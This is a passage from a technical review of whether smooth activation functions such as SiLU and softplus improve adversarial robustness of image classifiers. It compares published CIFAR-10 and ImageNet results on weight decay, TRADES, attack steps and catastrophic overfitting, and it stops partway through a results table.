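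For the enlarged weights, raising α is thus the same as starting from larger values, multiplying the learning rate by α² and dividing the weight decay by α². For the weights that shrink, the changes are reversed. *μpscaling small models* (2026) proves this kind of exact equivalence for rescaled weights, including the adjustments to the learning rate and weight decay. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes a similar symmetry and notes that operations such as gradient clipping can break it.

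ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which cancels changes in the scale of the preceding weights, so α can be absorbed into the learned gain and shift that follow each normalization. Parametric Swish with α = 14 is then equivalent to plain SiLU with gains that start 14 times as large, final-layer weights that start one-fourteenth as large, and learning rates and weight decays changed by a factor of 196 for these parameters. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, SiLU scored 48.08% and parametric Swish with α = 14 scored 54.79%. With the equivalent settings, a SiLU network could have trained the same way and gained the same 6.7 points.

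A network with a low α can represent every function that one with a high α can. If it fits worse, that is because training from the usual starting weights, at the usual learning rate, does not reach those functions. The claim that too little curvature limits a network's expressivity is therefore better read as a claim about training.

Rescaling also makes the Hessian evidence harder to interpret. The second derivative with respect to $u$ is smaller than the one with respect to $w$ by a factor of α², even though the two networks behave identically. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) pointed out that a change of parameters can make the same minimum look flat or sharp, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) applies this point to many of the flatness measures in use. The low values that Yu and colleagues found between 4 and 10 may therefore partly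 reflect the size of the weights.

The algebra applies only within a family, so it does not explain why three families should do best at the same peak value. It also cannot turn ReLU into a smooth function, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x)/\alpha=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Smooth families therefore have an adjustable sharpness that ReLU lacks.

### Lowering the curvature of the whole network

Since the weights can undo a change in α, anyone who wants a network with low curvature has to restrain the weights too. Srinivas and colleagues did this without adversarial training. They used a shifted softplus that passes through zero,

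$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1+e^{\alpha x}}{2},$$

because ordinary softplus grows without limit as α approaches zero, while this version approaches $x/2$. The network learned α under a penalty for high values. They also fixed the largest stretching factor of each convolution at 1 and penalized the scaling in batch normalization.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this reduced the average curvature relative to the gradient from 271 to 70, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. But accuracy under a small attack, of Euclidean length 0.1, rose only from 37.6% to 39.7%. Penalizing the size of the gradient instead raised it to 61.1%, and using both penalties raised it to 63.4%, close to the 64.7% from adversarial training.

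### SiLU against ReLU under different recipes

The ranking of fixed activations changes with the training recipe, as it should if sharpness is largely a training setting. This happens even among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack. SiLU scored 2.2 points higher than ReLU in the PGD training of Dai and colleagues, and 0.5 points higher when they used TRADES. It scored 2.4 points lower in the experiments of Yu, Wang and colleagues, and 3.3 points lower under DAJAT. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that SiLU did better than GELU, whereas GELU did better under DAJAT on CIFAR-10. A peak second derivative between 4 and 10 is therefore a sensible starting point for CIFAR networks with similar training, but there is little reason to expect that range to be best elsewhere.

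## The case that training settings matter more: tuned comparisons on CIFAR-10

Two large, independent studies of training settings from 2020 are the best evidence that the choice of activation matters little. On wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best smooth function raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point at most, while an ordinary setting such as weight decay could change it by more than five points.

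### Weight decay against softplus

Pang and colleagues trained two Wide ResNets, WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20, with PGD-10. The first has 34 layers and ten times the basic number of channels, and the second is twice as wide. They kept the checkpoint from each run with the best accuracy under PGD-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. Their softplus used α = 10, the sharpness that Xie and colleagues had recommended for ImageNet.

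| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| ReLU, weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| ReLU, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.26% |
| Softplus, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.70% | 53.64% |

On the WRN-34-10, raising the weight decay adds 5.76 points. Replacing ReLU with softplus then adds 0.51, less than a tenth as much. Under PGD-10, the softplus network is slightly worse than the ReLU network (56.44% against 56.60%), so the direction of the effect depends on the attack.

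Of the 21 published methods that Pang and colleagues tabulated, 13 used a low weight decay, below 5 × 10⁻⁴. The problem was hard to see from clean accuracy, which stayed within 0.3 points across the three weight decays on the WRN-34-10. Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first, but robust overfitting also began sooner. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate early, before overfitting began, the highest weight decay still gave the most robust network.

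A new method tested with a good weight decay could therefore appear to beat an old one tested with a poor weight decay by several points, even if the new method contributes nothing. The same could happen with a new activation function.

But the activation can still have a real effect even if weight decay has a large one, and an experiment that holds weight decay fixed can isolate it. Evidence that smooth functions only compensate for poor settings would have to show their advantage shrinking as the settings improve. Pang and colleagues trained these softplus networks only at the highest of the three weight decays, which was also the best for ReLU. They therefore found a small gain under a good ReLU recipe, but did not measure the gain under a bad one or under a recipe tuned for softplus.

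### TRADES and network size

Most leading CIFAR-10 recipes use TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write its loss as

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

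$f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on clean images. The divergence term penalizes any change in the probabilities within the perturbation limit, whether or not the original answer was correct, and a larger β gives it more weight. This β is unrelated to the one in parametric Swish. The divergence has its minimum of zero at $\delta=0$, so its gradient there is zero and the attack has to start from a random perturbation.

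Pang and colleagues also compared softplus with ReLU under TRADES, with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and batch normalization in test mode during the attack.

| Network, perturbation limit | ReLU, AutoAttack | Softplus, AutoAttack | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8/255 | 49.06% | 50.51% | +1.45 | +0.92 |
| WRN-34-10, 8/255 | 53.80% | 53.88% | +0.08 | −1.24 |
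| WRN-34-10, 0.031 | 54.64% | 54.20% | −0.44 | −0.68 |
| WRN-34-20, 8/255 | 54.39% | 54.21% | −0.18 | −0.92 |
| WRN-34-20, 0.031 | 54.42% | 54.32% | −0.10 | −1.50 |

Softplus improves both the clean accuracy and the robustness of the ResNet-18. On the wide networks, it lowers clean accuracy and brings no real gain in robustness. The largest loss of robustness, 0.44 points, is probably due to one lucky ReLU run. Five runs of that ReLU network averaged 54.28% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the softplus network is only 0.08 points below that average.

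Pang and colleagues inferred that smooth activations help more when a network is too small for the task. The results fit this explanation, since a WRN-34-10 has more than four times as many weights as a ResNet-18. Singla and colleagues also found that SiLU's advantage disappeared in the widest networks. However, the inference is based on only one small network, two large ones and one smooth function. The ResNet-18 gained 1.45 points from the smooth activation when trained with TRADES, so TRADES's penalty on changes in the output does not by itself remove the need for a smooth activation.

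### Why one weight decay does not suit every activation

Pang and colleagues compared eight activations on ResNet-18, this time with PGD training. SELU in the table is a rescaled ELU with a corner at zero, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

| Activation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, α = 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.80% | 54.30% |
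| ReLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.52% | 53.58% |
| LeakyReLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.11% | 53.25% |
| GELU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 80.42% | 52.21% |
| ELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.17% | 52.08% |
| CELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 81.37% | 51.37% |
| SELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.88% | 49.53% |
| Tanh | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.13% | 49.12% |

They concluded that networks seem to do better on CIFAR-10 with activation functions that never return negative values, since the two functions that lead the table, ReLU and softplus, are the only ones in it with this property. Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison contradicts this as a general rule, because its most robust function was parametric Swish, which returns negative values.

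Weight decay also makes the ranking harder to interpret. The low value that the bottom four functions needed encourages robust overfitting, and the wide ReLU networks lost more than five points even at twice that value, 1 × 10⁻⁴. ELU's deficit of 1.5 points could come from the function itself or from the use of only two weight decay settings, both unsuitable. A value between them might have worked better.

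A short calculation suggests why the functions differ in this way. It is an inference from the formulas and not a result from the papers. In common software, weight decay shrinks batch normalization's learned gains and shifts along with everything else, unless the experimenter excludes them. For ReLU this does little harm, because shrinking both by the same factor only scales down the output, and the next layer can undo that. SiLU can be split into a linear part and a nonlinear part:

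$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{2}\Big(1+\tanh\frac{x}{2}\Big).$$

At an input of 1, SiLU's nonlinear part is 46% as large as its linear part. If weight decay reduces the gain to a fifth, the same unit receives 0.2 and the ratio falls to 10%. For ReLU, the ratio is 100% at any scale. Smaller gains therefore make a SiLU network more linear, and a linear network cannot fit the training images well. ELU, CELU and tanh have the same problem because they are also almost linear near zero. Softplus at α = 10 bends within about 0.1 of zero, so it stays nonlinear at much smaller gains, which would explain why it did well at ReLU's weight decay.

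Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found direct evidence that weight decay settings matter. In a study of more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks, they chose a weight decay separately for ReLU, SiLU, softplus and GELU, which is closer to tuning the recipe for each function than anything in the 2020 studies. They report that excluding batch normalization's gains and shifts from weight decay is crucial for smooth functions to work well. Even then, the results depended on the dataset and the recipe. SiLU's advantage appeared under their longer recipe, which trains for 400 epochs with TRADES and averages the weights during training.

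Huang and colleagues nevertheless used ReLU in their final design. They reached 61.1% under AutoAttack without additional data by rearranging the layers within each block and making the network deeper and narrower. Gowal and colleagues had reached 57.20% in the same setting with SiLU and a WRN-70-16. The two networks differ in too many ways to compare the activations, but a ReLU network was still able to beat the best SiLU result from two years earlier.

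### Six activations with and without extra images

Gowal and colleagues ran the most careful early comparison of activations on CIFAR-10. They trained a WRN-28-10 with PGD-10 and tested it with the two PGD-based parts of AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. They ran everything twice, first on CIFAR-10 alone and then with 500,000 added photographs from a larger collection. An ordinary classifier had labelled the added photographs. Weight decay was 5 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. The changes in the table are relative to ReLU.

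| Activation | Clean | Robust | Change | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.85% | 50.80% | – | 90.93% | 58.41% | – |
| SiLU | 85.60% | 51.40% | +0.60 | 91.03% | 59.54% | +1.13 |
| LeakyReLU | 85.21% | 51.00% | +0.20 | 90.77% | 58.55% | +0.14 |
| GELU | 85.67% | 50.66% | −0.14 | 91.09% | 59.37% | +0.96 |
| Softplus | 83.59% | 50.61% | −0.19 | 89.87% | 57.83% | −0.58 |
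| ELU | 81.87% | 49.20% | −1.60 | 89.13% | 56.48% | −1.93 |

The paper's text puts SiLU's gain without extra images at 0.8 points, but the table gives 0.6. SiLU's gain in clean accuracy is 0.75, which is close to 0.8, so the text may quote the wrong column.

Ten runs of the ReLU network varied by ±0.23 points without the extra images and ±0.25 with them. With the extra images, the gains of 1.13 points for SiLU and 0.96 for GELU are clearly larger than this noise. Without them, GELU and softplus are indistinguishable from ReLU, and SiLU's gain of 0.6 points is less certain. ReLU's figure is an average over ten runs, but for each of the other functions, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and reported the one that did better on held-out images. If the ±0.23 is a standard deviation, choosing the better of two runs raises the result by at most about 0.13 points on average.

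Other changes to the same baseline put these numbers in proportion.

| Change to the ReLU baseline, no extra images | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removing weight decay | −5.06 |
| Replacing the network with a WRN-34-20 | +2.11 |
| Averaging the weights during training (best setting) | +1.51 |
| Using TRADES | +1.11 |
| Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 | +0.88 |
| Turning a fifth of the training images grey | +0.69 |
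| Replacing ReLU with SiLU | +0.60 |

Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice". They also found that the ranking of the other functions changed when they added data, and that smoother functions did not reliably produce more robust models. They still used SiLU in the recipe for their strongest models, along with TRADES, weight averaging and a much larger network. That is sensible when a small gain takes almost no extra effort, but the resulting record of 65.88% with extra images is little evidence of how much SiLU helped.

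Pang and colleagues ranked softplus first on ResNet-18, and Gowal and colleagues may have got a different result because they tested a quite different version of the function. They mention no sharpness parameter, which normally means α = 1. At that setting, softplus has a peak second derivative of 0.25, a tenth of the value at α = 10, so it resembles a straight line over a much wider range. They also trained ELU with the weight decay that Pang and colleagues had found far too high for it. The table may therefore mainly measure how badly a ReLU training recipe suits softplus and ELU.

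### Plentiful data and underfitting

Results differ on whether smooth functions help more when data are plentiful. SiLU and GELU gained more when Gowal and colleagues added images, but Dai and colleagues found the reverse for SiLU. The table shows SiLU's robust accuracy under strong attacks minus ReLU's.

| SiLU minus ReLU | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10, 500,000 photographs | +0.60 | +1.13 |
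| Dai and colleagues, WRN-28-10, 6 million generated images | +1.53 | −4.17 |
| Dai and colleagues, ResNet-18, 6 million generated images | +2.20 | +0.40 |
| Dai and colleagues, ResNet-18 with TRADES, 6 million generated images | +0.5 | −2.5 |

Dai and colleagues also ran a comparison that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. There, adding the generated images increased SiLU's deficit from 0.5 points to 1.0. Extra data reduced SiLU's relative performance in all four of their comparisons, on both small and large networks.

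Underfitting explains these results better than the amount of data does. With TRADES, the SiLU network's clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.5% when the generated images were added, while the ReLU network reached 82.2% with the same images. So the SiLU network was not fitting the data well enough to benefit from the extra images. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, SiLU showed no sign of underfitting. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than ReLU's both with and without extra data, and it was also more robust.

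The CIFAR-10 experiments of Xie and colleagues also fit this explanation. Like SiLU, ELU fitted the training images worse than ReLU, with training error 10.6 points higher, and made the network less robust. Softplus, SmoothReLU and GELU improved robustness at similar clean accuracy, though GELU's gain in robustness was only 0.7 points.

Xie and colleagues attributed the exceptions to CIFAR-10's sensitivity to training settings and left the search for better settings to future work. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens their general claim, because tuning that might remove the losses on CIFAR-10 might also remove some of the gains. It also leaves open whether SiLU or the training settings caused the losses. Stutz and colleagues later trained a SiLU network that fitted attacked training images better than its ReLU counterpart.

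Smooth functions don't always hurt a network that underfits. Softplus helped the small network in Pang and colleagues' experiments, which they explained by the network's lack of capacity. The ResNet-50 that Xie and colleagues trained on ImageNet was far from fitting its training images, yet SiLU improved it by 9.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the effect of a smooth function seems to depend on whether it fits the data worse than ReLU *under the recipe in use*. Low-curvature functions such as SiLU are prone to fitting worse when weight decay keeps the gains small or training is too short for the gains to grow, while sharper ones, such as softplus at α = 10, are less prone to it.

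### Eleven activations under a weak attack

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* that ReLU was the best choice for keeping both clean and robust accuracy high, but their study is weak evidence. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eleven activation functions, seven of them smooth, using a training set that included PGD-7 examples and images with random noise. They used the same weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and initial learning rate of 0.001 for all eleven functions, and either held the learning rate constant or reduced it in steps. The initial rate was a hundredth of the one Pang and colleagues used.

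| Robust accuracy (FGSM) | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 67.96% | 50.67% |
| Softplus, α = 1 | 49.72% | 58.86% |
| CELU | 42.02% | 57.64% |
| SiLU | 38.85% | 45.45% |
| GELU | 38.25% | 37.54% |

ReLU led softplus by 18 points with a constant learning rate but trailed it by eight with a decaying one. The number of attack steps in training also changed the ranking. In shorter runs of 100 epochs, CELU beat ReLU by 8.9 points with PGD-14 training and by 7.0 with PGD-21, where it also had higher clean accuracy.

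The main problem is the test. Dang and colleagues compared the activations only under FGSM, a single-step attack, and added random noise to the test images as a further defence. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the perturbation limit of 0.031. It can disrupt a perturbation computed on the clean image, but an attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. High accuracy in this test therefore does not necessarily mean that harmful perturbations are hard to find.

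Chance may also strongly affect the results. Elsewhere in the paper, ReLU networks with apparently the same settings scored 65.41% with a constant learning rate and 55.95% with a decaying one, 2.6 and 5.3 points away from the table's figures. These differences are larger than most of the effects that other researchers attribute to the activation. Dang and colleagues give good evidence that rankings depend on the training settings, but no evidence that ReLU would lead under AutoAttack or if the settings were tuned for each function.

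### The activation in the leading CIFAR-10 models

The strongest CIFAR-10 models nonetheless use SiLU. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many sizes on generated images, all with SiLU, and their best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their WRN-94-16 first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, although Bunzel's compilation contains a somewhat higher score.

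This does not show that SiLU made the difference, because Bartoldson and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data, but never the activation. They used TRADES, weight averaging, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a Wide ResNet, as Gowal and colleagues had in 2020, and seem to have kept SiLU along with these other settings. The large change was in the data. The best model trained on 300 million generated images, 600 times the number of images that Gowal and colleagues added.

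Work from 2026 continues the habit. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters Achieve Supralinear and Scalable Adversarial Robustness in CNNs* (2026) tests a new way of preprocessing the input on Wide ResNets with Swish, a choice carried over from earlier work. These networks were trained with TRADES and generated images, which took too much compute to repeat the runs enough times to report standard deviations. Small gains still count as progress at this level. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a training signal from the internal representations of an image generator raised a WRN-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86% under AutoAttack. That gain of 0.55 points is about the size of SiLU's in the comparison without extra images, so an activation that adds half a point would still be useful.

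None of these studies isolates the activation's effect. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each range of dataset sizes using SiLU, so substituting ReLU at those settings would favour SiLU, just as the matched comparisons of 2020 favoured ReLU. A fair comparison would tune the settings again for ReLU, including weight decay. It would not need to repeat the largest run, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, because the study's smallest network has only 6 million weights and its smallest training set has 5 million images. Repeating a few of the small runs with a tuned ReLU would show whether SiLU still helps when generated data are plentiful, and adding a larger network would show whether the advantage shrinks as networks grow.

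## How far the gain depends on the attack used in training and in testing

SiLU's 9.3-point gain on ImageNet came from training with PGD-1, the weakest attack in regular use. Gowal and colleagues noted this when their own ten-step training on CIFAR-10 gave gains of about one point at most. If a smooth activation helps by correcting a weak training attack, it should help less as that attack gets stronger, because extra steps correct the same errors. A smooth activation can also improve the weight updates, which would help regardless of the attack. When Xie and colleagues smoothed only the backward pass, better weight updates contributed more to the gain than the better training attack did.

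The attack used in testing also matters because an activation that makes it fail raises the measured robustness, even if harmful perturbations are as common as before.

### How one gradient step goes wrong

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

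FGSM maximizes the linear term in the Taylor expansion of the loss and ignores the quadratic term. If the loss is curved, the error from ignoring the quadratic term grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so doubling ε doubles the linear term but quadruples the error.

Two pixels are enough to make FGSM fail completely. Suppose that the change in loss is

$$0.3\,\delta_1+0.1\,\delta_2-\delta_1\delta_2$$

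and ε is 0.5. Both gradients are positive at the start, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.5. The linear part adds 0.2, but the product subtracts 0.25, so the attack *lowers* the loss by 0.05. The best perturbation raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which adds 0.35. PGD with steps of 0.25 sets off in the same direction as FGSM. After one step, however, the second pixel's gradient has changed from 0.1 to −0.15, so PGD turns that pixel around. It has added 0.15 to the loss after two steps and finds the best perturbation after four.

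For a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the output scores are zero away from the corners, so the expansion misses most of what goes wrong. An exact formula covers both kinds of network:

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g\cdot\delta=\int_0^1\big(\nabla L(x+t\delta)-\nabla L(x)\big)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

The error is the change in the gradient, added up along the path from the original image to the perturbed one. Gradual changes and jumps count equally, so a smooth activation reduces the error only if it makes the gradient change less over a distance of ε.

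### What extra steps add to a ReLU network

To measure the effect of the training attack, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with ReLU using 1 to 16 attack steps, with larger steps when there were fewer, and tested it with the same strong attacks they used to compare activations.

| Attack steps in training | Clean | Robust | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
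| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Without extra images, the second step adds 14.3 points and the next eight add 3.1. The weak attack is probably not the only reason the one-step figure is low. In single-step training, a model can suddenly lose all its robustness partway through, and Gowal and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. The clean accuracy of 70.31% would make sense if that checkpoint came from early in training, before such a collapse.

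The table gives a rough idea of how much a smooth activation could gain by improving the attack. On CIFAR-10, it could gain a lot with one attack step and very little with ten, which fits the 0.6 points that SiLU gained with ten-step training.

On ImageNet, by contrast, a second attack step raised the ReLU network's robustness by only 0.6 points in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The perturbation limit was half as large as on CIFAR-10, so a single step should be more accurate. Two steps do not solve the inner problem exactly, but if the weak attack explained most of SiLU's 9.3-point gain, the second step should have recovered more of it.

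### Training the loss to be nearly linear

Another way to make a weak attack accurate is to remove the bending that misleads it. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined the largest error of the linear approximation within the perturbation limit as

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

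During adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 with one or two attack steps, and the trained network had 0.0% robust accuracy. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the limit can change the loss by more than the linear prediction plus γ:

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

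Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep both terms small. For each image, a few steps of gradient ascent look for the perturbation $\delta^\star$ where the linear approximation is worst. The weight update then lowers

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta^\star\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|,$$

where λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The network trains on the loss of the clean image, and the perturbation serves only to measure how much the loss bends.

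With only two steps, the method reached 44.50% robust accuracy on a WRN-28-8, whereas two-step adversarial training reached 0.00%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained with two steps scored 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The ImageNet test used only 1,000 images, but the sampling error of about 1.6 points is much smaller than the difference.

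Qin and colleagues used softplus with α = 1 because their penalty requires a smooth loss. The competing methods used softplus too, so the main comparisons can't be used to isolate the effect of the activation. But they also trained ReLU versions of a WRN-40-8 with two of those methods. Training used 15 attack steps, and the test attacks get stronger from left to right.

| Training method and activation | Clean | PGD-20 | Untargeted | MultiTargeted |
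|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ReLU | 85.58% | 56.32% | 52.34% | 46.89% |
| Adversarial training, softplus | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES, ReLU | 86.25% | 53.38% | 51.76% | 50.84% |
| TRADES, softplus | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |

Under ordinary adversarial training, softplus gains 2.9 points in the hardest test. This gain is hard to attribute to a weak training attack, because Gowal and colleagues found that a ReLU network gains almost nothing from training with more than ten attack steps. With TRADES, softplus makes no clear difference to robustness.

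Low weight decay may be part of the explanation. Qin and colleagues appear to have used 2 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. Pang and colleagues found that a wide ReLU network did about 3.5 points worse at this setting, and that softplus gained only 0.51 points on a similar network at 5 × 10⁻⁴. However, the two studies used different sharpness values for softplus, and each result comes from a single run.

### Catastrophic overfitting

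Single-step training can also fail suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. The network's accuracy under PGD reached 40.1%, then dropped to 0.0% around epoch 23, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training images. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gradual decline that also occurs with strong attacks.

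FGSM training teaches the network to classify only one perturbed version of each image correctly, the one FGSM produces. The network can do this by becoming robust, or by making the loss curve so that FGSM produces a harmless perturbation, as in the two-pixel example. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single step was still nearly as effective as many. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the curvature by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the perturbation limit. The directions of the two gradients were much less similar after the collapse. GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradients aligned, prevented the collapse.

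A random start helps, but only up to a point. With the recommended step size of 1.25ε, it raised the largest limit at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was again 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the benefit comes from shorter perturbations. For an image with $d$ pixel values and a step size $\eta$ of at most 2ε, the average squared length after projection is

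$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2=d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}-\frac{\eta^3}{6\varepsilon}\right).$$

At $\eta=1.25\varepsilon$ this equals $0.79\,d\varepsilon^2$, compared with $d\varepsilon^2$ for FGSM, and the quadratic error is smaller in about the same proportion. Shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.35% robust accuracy with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Ordinary FGSM reached 36.35%.

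Other remedies also keep the activation unchanged. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) starts from stronger noise and does not clip the perturbation afterwards. This prevents the collapse at larger perturbation limits than a random start does. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), even this method collapses when the limit is large enough. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) modifies single-step training by penalizing the linear approximation's error, with a penalty much like that of Qin and colleagues.

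### Whether smooth activations prevent the collapse

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*. Xie, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is a co-author. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM without a random start and evaluated the final checkpoint, so early stopping could not hide a collapse. With ReLU, robust accuracy fell to zero. SiLU, GELU, ELU and softplus largely or completely prevented this collapse.

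Training tended to be more stable with more gently curved functions. When Li, Liu and colleagues varied the sharpness of softplus, lower values of α gave steadier training. Curvature can explain this difference, but continuity of the derivative cannot, because every version of softplus has a continuous derivative. The peak second derivative does not fully predict stability, since ELU was more stable than GELU even though ELU's peak is slightly higher.

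The best results came with α = 2, which gives the activation the same peak second derivative as SiLU. The table also includes a different remedy, a larger stride in the first layer, which makes the network sample the image more coarsely.

| Training attack and changes to the network | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, ReLU | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| FGSM with random start, ReLU | 86.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% |
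| FGSM, softplus | 74.9% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| FGSM, ReLU, larger stride | 83.1% | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| FGSM, softplus, larger stride | 82.1% | 49.8% | 46.4% |

Softplus makes plain FGSM training more robust than FGSM training with a random start, but it lowers clean accuracy by 11.4 points. Lower curvature makes it harder for the network to distort the loss so that FGSM misses strong attacks, and it may also make it harder to fit the images. With the larger stride, however, softplus lowers clean accuracy by only one point. It also raises accuracy under AutoAttack by two points in that setting, where the network was already stable, so its benefit isn't limited to preventing the collapse.

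In harder settings, softplus still prevented a complete collapse. On a WRN-34-10, training with a random start and ReLU ended at 0%. FGSM with softplus reached 44.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.2% for PGD-10 with ReLU. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, softplus gave 25.2% robust accuracy under PGD-50, but only 35.2% clean accuracy. A penalty on the first layer's weights gave the same robustness and 59.3% clean accuracy.

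Networks with smooth activations can still lose their robustness when the training attack has only one or two steps. The networks that Qin and colleagues trained this way ended with 0.00% robust accuracy, apparently with softplus, their standard choice on CIFAR-10. If these runs used their usual step size of 0.1, more than three times ε, the first step pushed every pixel to the limit wherever it started, so the random start could not shorten the perturbation. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report a similar collapse on ImageNet for a Swin transformer, a type of image classifier with smooth activations, under single-step training with a random start. It was still robust at epoch 43, but by epoch 57 it scored 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD-100. Even Xie and colleagues used early stopping in their longest runs with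 SiLU, as a precaution against catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) traces some collapses to features of the training images, so the activation is not the only possible cause.

Preventing a collapse cannot explain the 2020 ImageNet gain, because the ReLU network did not collapse. It still had 33.0% accuracy under PGD-200 at the end of training.

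### Three attack steps on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared activations under a stronger training attack. They started from a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the networks for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained a copy of each with PGD-3 for 50 epochs at a limit of 4/255.

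A second copy of each network had no attack at all. If the loss is nearly linear, its largest value within the perturbation limit is approximately

$$L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the pixel gradients. Training can lower this expression directly, using only clean images. The ResNet-50 runs gave equal weight to the loss and the gradient penalty, which matches the formula up to a constant factor.

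| Activation | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, AutoAttack | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% | 16.94% | 6.82% |
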